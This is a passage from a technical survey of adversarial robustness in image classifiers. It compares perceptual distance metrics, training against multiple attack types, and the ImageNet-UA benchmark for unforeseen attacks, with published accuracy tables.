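R-LPIPS uses adversarial training instead. Its training data, BAPPS, contains small image patches, each with two distorted versions and people's judgments of which is closer to the original. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues added adversarial noise to one of the two versions and adjusted the channel weights, leaving AlexNet unchanged. Under noise of 8/255 on that version, average agreement with people over six kinds of distortion was about 62%, a modest gain over 60% for LPIPS.

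A third approach gives a guarantee. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a network whose output list f(x) can never move further than the L2 size of the change to the image. The list always has length 1, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. For any added noise δ,

|d(x₁, x₂) − d(x₁ + δ, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The guarantee also covers choosing which of two images is closer to a reference. Suppose their distances from the reference are 0.2 and 0.6, a difference of 0.4, and the distance between the two images' output lists is 0.8. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives 0.5, so L2 noise smaller than 0.5 on the reference cannot reverse the choice. LipSim learned to imitate DreamSim, an accurate but fragile distance measure that combines three large networks.

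The strongest results come from Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They started with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and trained its image network to minimise

max over δ of ‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂²,

with L∞ noise of up to 4/255. The new network's output for a noisy image must therefore stay close to the original network's output for the clean one. The table compares the resulting distance, R-CLIP, with earlier ones. Each figure is the share of human choices that the distance matched, with or without noise of 4/255 on the reference. NIGHTS is a collection of human choices between larger synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, colour and the number of objects.

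| Distance | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP, ordinary | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| R-CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| R-CLIP, further trained on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

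Robust training improved CLIP's agreement with people even on clean images. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses details that noise easily disturbs and that mean little to people. But the comparisons in BAPPS, which include blurs and other distortions, are closer to the fine ones PAT needs. On BAPPS, even the best distance in the table matched only 30.2% of human choices under attack, so R-CLIP is still far from d*.

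Croce and colleagues tested R-CLIP on similarity judgements and on finding matching images, such as detecting explicit pictures disguised with noise, but didn't use it to train a classifier. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues likewise left PAT with R-LPIPS to future work. The best evidence for perceptual training therefore still comes from LPIPS, and *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) cites Laidlaw and colleagues' method as its example.

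Researchers also still commonly use LPIPS to judge attacks. *DASH* (2025) combines several norm-bounded attacks and limits the result with measures of visual quality, including LPIPS. Against adversarially trained networks, its success rate was up to 20.63% higher than AdvAD's, an earlier perceptual attack, and its images scored better on visual quality. But those scores come from the same kinds of measures that limited the attack, so they can't replace a test with people.

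### Visible changes with the same meaning

A perceptual distance would leave out many changes that keep a picture's meaning, even if no attacker could fool it. LPIPS compares activations position by position. If a photograph of a cat is rotated, the ear in one image lines up with background in the other, and the distance can be large although the label is the same. E-LPIPS has the same problem because it transforms both images in the same way.

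A measure that matched human judgement more closely wouldn't remove it either. People can see that a cat has turned around or that a photograph is badly blurred, so an accurate measure of perceived difference should put these images far from the original. Raising the limit to include them could also let in pictures of other things, as with the goldfinch and the pineapple.

PAT's results on random blur are consistent with this limited scope. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much blur at five levels of severity increased a network's error, divided by the increase for AlexNet. The ratio was 0.57 after ordinary training, 0.36 after L2 training and 0.35 to 0.36 after PAT, so PAT did almost no better than L2 training.

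Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a broad benchmark of defences against several or unforeseen attacks, in which the best defence kept only 3.3% accuracy under the attack that hurt it most. They argue that defenders should plan to update a classifier whenever a new kind of attack appears, because a single training set is unlikely to cover every kind.

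## Training against several attacks at once

Perceptual training uses one distance measure to cover many attacks. A more direct approach is to list the attacks that matter and train on all of them. This takes more computation, and the trainer has to decide how to combine the attacks. The resulting model also tends to be less robust than the results of training on each attack alone would suggest, because protection against one attack can interfere with protection against another.

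### The worst attack or the average attack

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh compare two training objectives. Let Aₖ(x) be the altered version of image x that attack k finds. The first objective trains on the most harmful version:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over k of loss(θ, Aₖ(x), y) ].

The second objective replaces the maximum over attacks k with the mean. If three attacks on a picture produce losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.4, the first objective trains only on the third altered picture, while the second trains on all three, with a mean loss of 0.9. The first matches an attacker who picks whichever attack works best on each picture. Both require running every attack on every picture, so computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

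Tramèr and Boneh prove that some pairs of attacks leave no good solution under either objective. Their simplified task has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with it. If 10,000 weak features each average 0.02 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1, their sum averages 200 times the label, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum then gives the correct label about 98% of the time.

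L∞ noise of 0.04 can shift every weak feature's average from 0.02 to −0.02, so that together they indicate the wrong label. The same noise barely changes the strong feature. An L1 change of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can move the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

L∞ noise can reverse the weak features of an example labelled +1, and an L1 change can reverse the strong feature of an example labelled −1. In both altered examples, the strong feature then tends to point to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The two kinds follow exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks can therefore average at most 50%, which is no better than guessing. The proof shows that such conflicts can exist, but real pictures are far more complicated than this task.

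### How large the conflict is in practice

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh found a much milder conflict. They capped L∞ noise at 4/255, half the usual limit, and L1 noise at about 7.8. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if every attack on it fails.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ noise | L1 noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 noise only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
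| Average of both | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Worst of both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If defending against one attack had not conflicted with defending against the other, one network could have matched the networks trained against a single attack and kept up to 66.2% accuracy under both attacks. The best network scored about five points lower and lost almost no accuracy on clean images.

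A second test paired L∞ noise with rotations and shifts. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) had shown that rotations and shifts alone can greatly reduce accuracy. The attack has only three settings, which are the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. Tramèr and Boneh allowed up to 30 degrees and 3 pixels in either direction. They trained on the worst of ten random combinations and tested with a systematic search through the whole range. The search reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.7% to 5.9% and left a network trained only on L∞ noise with about 9%. Training on the worse of the two attacks gave 65.7% accuracy against both, again about five points below the ideal.

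MNIST was harder, although its digits are simpler. Specialist networks kept 91.1% accuracy under L∞ noise, 78.5% under L1 noise and 71.8% under L2 noise, but the best network trained on all three kept only 52.4% under all of them. Tramèr and Boneh trace part of this shortfall to hidden gradients. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, and the networks learned filters that ignore values below about 0.3. L∞ noise of up to 0.3 can't activate these filters. L1 and L2 attacks can change a pixel by more than that, but the filter's slope at 0 is zero, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to change. A network trained only on L∞ noise kept 78.1% accuracy under L2 PGD but 14.0% under an L2 attack that uses no gradients. Training against PGD can favor hidden gradients, because they lower the training loss without making the network robust.

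### A single search across several norms

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, object that both objectives run a separate search for each norm, and no search can use what another has found. Their multi steepest descent combines the searches:

1. From the current change δ, take one step suited to each norm, and bring each result back within that norm's limit.
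2. Compute the loss for each result and keep the one with the highest.
3. Repeat from there.

The L∞ step moves every value by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step changes only the few values with the steepest slopes. The search can switch between these steps at any point. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1.

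| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 noise only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst attack | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average attack | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Against L∞ noise, the model trained with multi steepest descent scored less than three points below the model trained only on that noise, and it classified three times as many pictures correctly under every attack. The worst-attack objective did worse than averaging here, even though it directly targets accuracy under every attack. On MNIST it did better, with 42.1% against 34.9% for averaging, while multi steepest descent reached 58.4%. Maini and colleagues found the simpler objectives hard to tune. On MNIST, worst-attack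 training passed 40% with only a tenth of the settings they tried, while their own method passed 50% with about 40% of them.

### One random attack at a time

In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) repeated the comparison with a larger network and slightly different limits. Multi steepest descent again did best of the three, with 42.7% accuracy under all attacks, but it led the worst-attack objective by only three points. Each of the three methods took 16 to 17 hours to train, compared with 4.5 hours for L∞ noise alone.

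To save time, Madaan and colleagues pick one attack at random for each batch of pictures. This took 5.5 hours and gave 35.0% accuracy under all attacks, slightly more than averaging over every attack. They then add a second network, a noise generator, which learns what kind of noise is useful to train on. Each batch goes through these steps:

1. Alter the pictures with the randomly chosen attack.
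2. Give the generator the clean pictures and some random numbers. It returns noise, which the method keeps within the chosen attack's limit.
3. Make a trial update of the classifier on the noisy pictures.
4. Measure the trial classifier's loss on the attacked pictures, and adjust the generator to lower it.
5. Make new noisy pictures with the adjusted generator. Update the real classifier on the attacked pictures, with a penalty if its predictions for the clean, attacked and noisy versions disagree.

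The generator therefore isn't an attacker, since it learns to lower the classifier's loss.

The full method reached 41.4% accuracy under all attacks in 8.4 hours, about half the time multi steepest descent took for nearly the same robustness. Most of the gain came from the penalty on disagreement, which reached 40.6% even when plain random noise replaced the generator's noise. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 80.3%, and the generator recovered 1.4 points of that loss. The generator made a larger difference on SVHN, where it raised accuracy under all attacks from 31.1% to 34.2%.

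Drawing one attack per batch also means that adding attacks to the list takes little extra computation. When Madaan and colleagues added rotations and shifts, CIFAR-10 accuracy against them rose from 52.4% to 68.9%. But each attack then appears in a smaller share of the batches, and the networks are still never trained on a picture with two attacks applied to it.

### Chains of attacks

An attacker can combine attacks, for example by rotating a picture slightly and then adding noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested mixtures that use part of each attack's limit, such as 40% of the rotation limit and 60% of the noise limit. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on both attacks, the best mixture reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L∞ with L1 noise had less effect, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for a linear classifier, a mixture of two kinds of norm-bounded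 noise is never stronger than the better of the two alone, but a mixture of noise and rotation can be.

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, apply whole attacks one after another. Their chain has up to six operations:

- any shift in hue
- a change in saturation by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3
- a change in contrast by the same range of factors
- a brightness change of up to 0.2
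- a rotation of up to 10 degrees
- L∞ noise of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet

The first five each have a single setting. The attack tunes each setting by gradient ascent, keeps it within its range, and passes the altered picture to the next operation.

The order in which an attack applies its changes affects the result. A pixel value of 0.4 becomes 0.78 if the attack first adds 0.2 for brightness and then multiplies by 1.3 for contrast, but 0.72 in the opposite order. Against an ImageNet network trained on L∞ noise, a hue shift followed by noise succeeded on 72.3% of the pictures, while noise followed by a hue shift succeeded on 64.6%.

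Six operations can be applied in 720 different orders, so the attack searches for a harmful one. It keeps a table with a row for each position in the chain and a column for each operation. At each position, it applies every operation and blends the results, using the numbers in that row as each operation's share of the blend. It then uses the gradient of the loss on the blended image to determine which shares to raise. After each adjustment, it rounds the table to a real order. With two operations, for example, shares of 0.7 for hue and 0.3 for rotation in the first row would put hue first.

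Hsiung and colleagues' defence, generalized adversarial training (GAT), trains a network on these chains. It is unrelated to Poursaeed and colleagues' Generative Adversarial Training, which uses StyleGAN images. GAT starts from a network already trained on L∞ noise because training from scratch was unstable. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual adversarial training for comparison.

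| Test | Ordinary training | L∞ noise | Perceptual training | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 95.2% | 87.0% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| Hue | 81.8% | 70.8% | 64.3% | 80.6% |
| Rotation | 88.1% | 79.5% | 74.1% | 78.0% |
| Brightness | 92.1% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 80.4% |
| L∞ noise (AutoAttack) | 0.0% | 49.2% | 30.2% | 41.9% |
| All except noise, chained | 44.2% | 21.3% | 17.5% | 66.6% |
| All six, chained | 0.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 21.8% |

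Compared with ordinary training, training on L∞ noise halved accuracy under the noise-free chain, while GAT raised it by 22 points. GAT also did far better than the other methods under the full chain, but still misclassified nearly four in five images. The ordinary network was more accurate than GAT against the single colour changes and rotations, because its clean accuracy was 13 points higher. In these tests, GAT would not help a defender who expects only one mild change at a time and no noise.

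Much of the gain came from searching for harmful settings. When Hsiung and colleagues applied random settings in random order and then trained on noise as usual, a larger network reached at most 47.5% accuracy under the noise-free chain, compared with 67.8% for GAT. Searching for the order during training helped less, raising ResNet-50's accuracy under the full chain from 18.8% to 21.8% while lengthening training from about 16 to 28 hours on eight GPUs.

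On ImageNet, GAT applied the attacks in random order during training, which took about three days on 64 GPUs. Accuracy under the full chain of attacks was 11.8%, compared with 2.8% after L∞ training, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 28.9% to 20.9%.

These scores may be too high. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour attack left an ordinary network with 5.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below the 81.8% measured under hue shifts here. Their attack also changed saturation and targeted a different network, but it tried up to 1,000 shifts per picture. The hue attack here took ten gradient steps around the colour wheel and could easily miss a harmful hue.

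### Separate filters for separate attacks

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, June 2026) offers an explanation for the conflict between noise and colour attacks. To recognise an object, a network has to respond to some direction u in pixel space, so its gradient needs a slope of at least C along u. The whole gradient must also be short to resist small noise, and it must have no slope in any colour direction to resist recolouring.

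Suppose u has length 1, with a component of 0.6 in the colour directions and 0.8 outside them. The shortest gradient with the required slope has length C. If the gradient must also have no component in the colour directions, only the 0.8 contributes to the slope, so the gradient's length must be at least C/0.8, or 1.25C. Small L2 noise then raises the loss by 25% more. This argument treats the loss as linear near the picture, so it covers only small changes.

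TaFD therefore uses different weights for different kinds of attack. It relies on the fact that noise mostly changes fine detail while recolouring mostly changes broad areas, the same contrast as in Yin and colleagues' account of blur and fog. During training, the method groups the known attacks by the frequencies they change, and a small classifier learns to recognise the groups. Special layers then filter the picture's frequencies and send the result to one of six sets of weights, called experts.

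Xie and colleagues used several methods to train models against two noise attacks and five colour attacks. The table gives results for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. RAMP is a method designed for several norms, and ACE is one of the colour attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ noise | ACE | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| Noise generator | 71.7% | 4.7% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
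| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

TaFD had the best average accuracy in five of six combinations of dataset and network. On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-34, it came third, with 12.2% compared with 14.1% for the noise generator. Worst-case accuracy is lower than these averages. On CIFAR-100, an attacker who could choose any of the seven attacks would reduce TaFD's accuracy to at most 13.6%. RAMP is worse by this measure too, at 2.9% or less, and neither network is robust.

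TaFD's average was 26.0% with a single expert, about the same as plain averaging. It rose to 29.4% with six experts and no frequency filters, so separate weights accounted for more than half of the improvement and the filters for the rest.

An attacker can target the small classifier to send the picture to the wrong expert. When Xie and colleagues added this goal to the attacks, the classifier's accuracy fell to almost zero for L∞ noise, but the network as a whole did not become less accurate. They suggest that noise disguised as another kind of attack does less harm. This is encouraging, but the noise attacks in these tests all relied on gradients, and choosing one expert blocks the gradient, so the attacks had to use a smooth approximation. Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that had seemed safe because they interfered with gradients.

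### Adapting to new attacks

The attacks used in training are still only a small part of what an attacker could try. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack, including norm-bounded noise, spatial changes and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but every network did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. The best of these worst-attack scores was the 3.3% that Dai, Xiang and colleagues cite. One very strong attack among the 180 tested is enough to produce a score this low, so the result depends heavily on the maximum strengths the testers chose.

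Dai, Xiang and colleagues propose to keep updating the network, an approach they call continual adaptive robustness. Training the network further on one new attack takes less computation than retraining it from scratch on all of them, but it may lose its protection against earlier attacks.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* penalizes changes in the class scores to try to limit this loss. If neither the old attack nor the new one can move the scores far from their values on the clean picture, the model's losses under the two attacks must be close to each other, so protection against one brings some protection against the other.

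The penalty can greatly reduce clean accuracy, though. In one set of runs, the networks trained only on Kaleidoscope, an attack that overlays coloured shapes on a picture. Average accuracy over twelve attacks rose from 34.6% without the penalty to 43.3% at its highest setting, while clean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 72.0%. Accuracy under all twelve attacks together rose from 0% to only 6.0%.

Updating also can't begin until someone notices the new attack and can reproduce it for training. Until then, the network's only protection is whatever carries over from the attacks it was trained on.

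## Testing defences on attacks they have not seen

Testers can estimate how well a classifier would withstand attacks that don't exist yet by holding some known attacks back until training is over. ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that includes the Pixel and Blur attacks, uses this method. Kang, Sun and colleagues published its first version in 2019 and scored networks on six attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues rebuilt it in 2023 with nineteen attacks, eight of which count towards the main score.

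### The rule and the recipe

Defenders may train on norm-bounded noise or other changes, but not on the attacks used for the score. Defences outside the laboratory often face attacks they were not trained on, too. Online advertisers, for example, alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers that learned from earlier adverts. Defenders may use the eleven extra attacks to tune their methods. They must let the attacker compute gradients, because Athalye and colleagues had shown that a defence can easily look strong by hiding them.

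All the attacks share one recipe. An attack is a function A that takes a picture x and a list of settings δ, and returns an altered picture:

x′ = A(x, δ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

PGD searches for the settings within the limit ε that most increase the classifier's loss. If A adds δ to the picture, the attack is ordinary norm-bounded noise. The Wood attack instead lays rings over the picture, like the grain of a sawn log. The rings come from the formula sin(√(u² + v²)), where u and v give a position in the picture, and PGD adjusts the formula's inputs.

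| Attack | Effect on the picture | What the search adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | Overlays rings | The inputs to the ring formula |
| Glitch | Greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar | The shifts |
| JPEG | Changes the frequency values that JPEG compression stores | Those values |
| Gabor | Covers parts of the picture with striped noise | The values from which the stripes are built |
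| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | The colour of each shape and the brightness of its border |
| Pixel | Makes the picture look lower in resolution | The strength in each block |
| Elastic | Bends the picture | How far each pixel moves |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes | The intensity of each flake |

The main score, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), is a network's average accuracy under these eight attacks. Each attack has three strengths, and UA2 is normally measured at the middle one.

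### People and networks on the same attacks

A low score would mean little if people couldn't recognise the attacked pictures either. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore paid online raters to label pictures from 200 ImageNet classes in a multiple-choice test. Four people rated each picture, and the majority answer counted. The raters could also mark a picture as too corrupted to label.

The raters labelled 95.4% of the clean pictures correctly and a reported 91.2% of the attacked ones, though the figures for the eight separate attacks average 90.8%. Glitch was the hardest attack, with 80.2% labelled correctly and 16.0% marked as corrupted or ambiguous. For every other attack, the raters got at least 90% right.

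People labelled 92.6% of the pixelated pictures correctly, while ten networks that Kaufmann and colleagues singled out scored between 0.3% and 17.2%. The people had an easier task because they chose among fewer classes than the networks, which had 1,000. But the network that scored 17.2% labelled 86.1% of clean pictures correctly with the same 1,000 classes, so the number of classes explains little of the gap.

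When the AI company OpenAI announced the 2019 version, it showed that an attack changes a picture more when the network is harder to fool. Pictures made to fool a very robust network might therefore also be harder for people to recognise.

### Noise training on ResNet-50

Adversarial training on noise improves UA2, but from a very low starting point. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. The last column is the average result across the seven attacks other than JPEG.

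| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 | JPEG attack | Other seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| L∞ noise, limit 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| L2 noise, limit 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 10.2% |

Both kinds of training lowered clean accuracy by at least 20 points. Lower limits reduced clean accuracy less but also raised UA2 less. An L∞ limit of 2/255 and an L2 limit of 1 each gave 69.1% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 6.4%.

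Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the baseline that new methods should beat, because its UA2 is nearly four points higher than that of L∞ training. But the whole difference comes from the JPEG attack, and the two networks are practically equal on the other seven. The JPEG attack adds noise to frequency values, so it is probably the closest of the eight to ordinary noise. L2 training evidently prepares a network for that attack, but this ResNet-50 comparison gives no evidence that it helps more than L∞ training against rings, snow or bending.

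The type of network also makes a large difference. A vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of small patches, reached a UA2 of 25.8% after training on L∞ noise of only 4/255. Its clean accuracy was 76.8%, slightly higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's.

### When more noise training reduces robustness

The 2019 version used a different score, UAR (unforeseen attack robustness), which compares a network with specialists. Testers run an attack at six strengths and compute

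UAR = 100 · (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the specialists' accuracies),

where the specialists are networks trained on that same attack. With just two strengths, a network that keeps 60% and 30% accuracy, compared with 80% and 70% for the specialists, would score 100 · 90/150 = 60. A score near 100 means that a network copes with a new attack about as well as one that trained on it.

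Testing at a range of strengths matters because a single mild attack can be misleading. A network trained on L2 noise seemed to resist elastic bending at small strengths but failed at larger ones.

For the 2019 version, Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows the results as they raised the limit in L∞ training. The held-out attacks were L1 noise, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

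| L∞ training limit | Clean accuracy | UAR for L∞ noise | Average UAR for held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Raising the training limit as far as 4/255 helped against every kind of attack on average. Raising it beyond 8/255 still improved the L∞ score for a while but lowered the score for the held-out attacks. Someone who tested only L∞ noise would have chosen a limit of 16/255 or 32/255 and got a network that was worse against the other attacks.

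Part of the decline occurred because the network performed worse on all pictures. Between 4/255 and 32/255, clean accuracy fell by about a sixth. But the average score for held-out attacks fell by a quarter, so the network also became more sensitive to them. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to L∞ noise.

L2 training did better. Its average score on the held-out attacks peaked at 50.7 and barely dropped when the limit doubled again. Training on both kinds of noise took twice the computation and raised the peak only to 50.9. The best specialised defences scored above 80 on the attacks they were trained on, so even the best general defence was far from being able to replace them.

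### Random changes and searched changes

Adversarial training looks harmful or helpful depending on whether the attacker searches for effective attack settings. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their eight attacks on ResNet-50 twice, once with random settings and once with settings found using PGD. AugMix and Mixup vary the training pictures without any attack. AugMix blends randomly altered copies of one picture, and Mixup blends different pictures.

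| Training | Average accuracy, random settings | Average accuracy, searched settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| L∞ noise, limit 8/255 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| L2 noise, limit 5 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

The two adversarially trained networks came last with random settings but first with searched settings. The reversal is mostly due to their lower accuracy on clean pictures. The ordinary network labels 76.1% of clean pictures correctly and keeps 73% of that accuracy under random changes. The L∞-trained and L2-trained networks keep 74% and 77% of their clean accuracy, but that accuracy is about 20 points lower. Adversarial training therefore makes the network worse at classifying pictures in general, not more sensitive to random snow or pixelation overall, and random changes are too mild for its extra resistance to compensate.

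A search changes this because it finds the few settings that do the most damage. When a search chooses the changes, the ordinary network keeps only 2% of its clean accuracy, while the L2-trained network keeps 25%. These changes don't have to look worse than random ones. In the 2019 version, Kang and colleagues found that light snow with carefully chosen flakes fooled a network more effectively than heavy random snow.

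Gradients are needed to find such settings. In a separate comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per picture left average accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search lowered it to 7.2%. Random search was enough for Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts, which have only two settings, but the ImageNet-UA attacks have many more.

Attacks are also much weaker when the attacker has to compute them on a different network from the target. Attacks computed directly on a small vision transformer left it with 6.5% average accuracy, while those computed on ResNet-50 left it with 60.0%, only nine points less than random settings did.

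In these tests, varied training pictures are the better defence against bad weather or a cheap camera, while adversarial training is better against an attacker who can compute gradients. Neither network in the table is anywhere near safe against such an attacker.

### Methods that improve on noise training

Several methods raise UA2 further, by an amount that depends on the baseline. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10, where scores are much higher because the networks choose among only ten classes and the attacks use different settings. PixMix blends training pictures with fractals and other complex patterns. The noise generator method, from Madaan and colleagues, trains against several norms and learns what noise to add.

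| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 7.4% |
| L2 noise, limit 2 | 95.5% | 21.4% |
| L∞ noise, limit 8/255 | 86.5% | 39.8% |
| L2 noise, limit 1 | 82.3% | 45.8% |
| L∞ noise, limit 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| Noise generator | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| L∞ noise, limit 4/255, with 50 million generated pictures | 92.4% | 51.5% |

Kaufmann and colleagues report that the noise generator raised UA2 by about 30 points, from 21.4% for the best noise-trained baseline to 51.1%. But the gain is only 11 points over their own L∞-trained network, which scored 39.8%, and about five over the network with the L2 limit of 1. The 21.4% baseline is also odd because its clean accuracy is almost as high as after ordinary training, although another network trained with half the noise limit lost more than 13 points.

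Plain L∞ training with a large set of generated pictures did as well as the noise generator and kept higher accuracy on clean images. The extra pictures may explain this, as they did for noise attacks in the work of Wang, Pang and colleagues. Training the noise generator on the same pictures would help test that explanation.

PixMix alone gave a UA2 of only 15.0%. Adding it to L∞ training at 4/255 raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. At 8/255, adding it raised UA2 by 6.0 points and clean accuracy by 2.8. Methods that improve robustness usually lower clean accuracy, so this is one of the more promising results on the benchmark. Kaufmann and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on ImageNet.

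They tested perceptual adversarial training, which limits how different the altered picture looks, on 100 ImageNet classes and got a UA2 of 26.2%. They compare this with 22.6% for noise training, but their detailed results include an L2-trained network with 25.0%, so the gain is closer to one point. Perceptual training kept more clean accuracy, at 75.0% compared with 71.6%. Adding Dai and colleagues' variation penalty, which discourages large differences between the features of altered pictures, raised UA2 to 29.5% and lowered clean accuracy to 69.4%.

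Some gains need no adversarial training. On the full ImageNet test, CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, raised ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 6.1% and its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.6%. ConvNeXt-V2, a modern convolutional network, scored 19.1%, compared with 10.6% for its predecessor of the same size. It adds a different normalisation layer and pretraining without labels. In the 2019 tests, AugMix raised the average UAR from 13.2 to 23.2, while training a larger network on about a billion pictures raised that network's score from 13.4 to 19.0.

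### An average can hide a fatal weakness

UA2 averages accuracy over the eight attacks, as if the attacker picked one at random, but a real attacker would try them all and keep whichever works. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* reports both average and worst-case accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks, using the eight ImageNet-UA attacks, L2 and L∞ noise, a spatial attack and recolouring.

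A network trained on L2 noise averaged 44.3% accuracy over the twelve attacks, but it classified only 0.1% of the pictures correctly under every one of them. For a network trained on L∞ noise, the figures were 48.7% and 1.3%. Under the spatial attack alone, accuracy was 0.8% for the L2 network and 6.3% for the L∞ network.

Penalizing a network for how far its class scores move when a picture is altered helps somewhat. The best result used plain random noise for the penalty, which takes little compute because it needs no search. For the L∞-trained network, this raised accuracy under all twelve attacks from 1.3% to 8.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.5% to 78.0%. The variation penalty raised accuracy under all twelve attacks to 5.1%.

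The share of images a network classifies correctly under every attack depends heavily on how many attacks the tester includes, since adding an attack can lower it but never raise it. With only L2 noise, L∞ noise, the spatial attack and recolouring, a searched penalty raised this share from 1.2% to 31.3% for an L2-trained network. With all twelve attacks and a penalty half as strong, the share was 5.9%.

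### DINOv2 and a stronger search

DINOv2, a vision transformer with no adversarial training, had the highest UA2 in Kaufmann and colleagues' ImageNet tests, at 27.7%, and a clean accuracy of 86.1%. It learned from unlabelled pictures, and its developers then added a simple classifier on top. Under the Kaleidoscope attack, it did better than the vision transformer trained on L∞ noise, with 46.2% accuracy compared with 8.1%. Under the JPEG attack, it did worse, with 14.3% compared with 52.6%.

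DINOv2 even seemed somewhat resistant to ordinary L∞ noise. Kaufmann and colleagues then repeated that test with two of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The table shows accuracy for DINOv2 and for ResNet-50 trained on L∞ noise.

| Noise limit | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, stronger search | DINOv2, PGD | DINOv2, stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 46.8% | 43.6% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 38.9% | 33.8% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
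| 8/255 | 23.9% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

DINOv2 only appeared to resist noise. Quadrupling the PGD attack's perturbation limit had lowered the model's accuracy by only about two points, which already suggested that the attack's search had got stuck.

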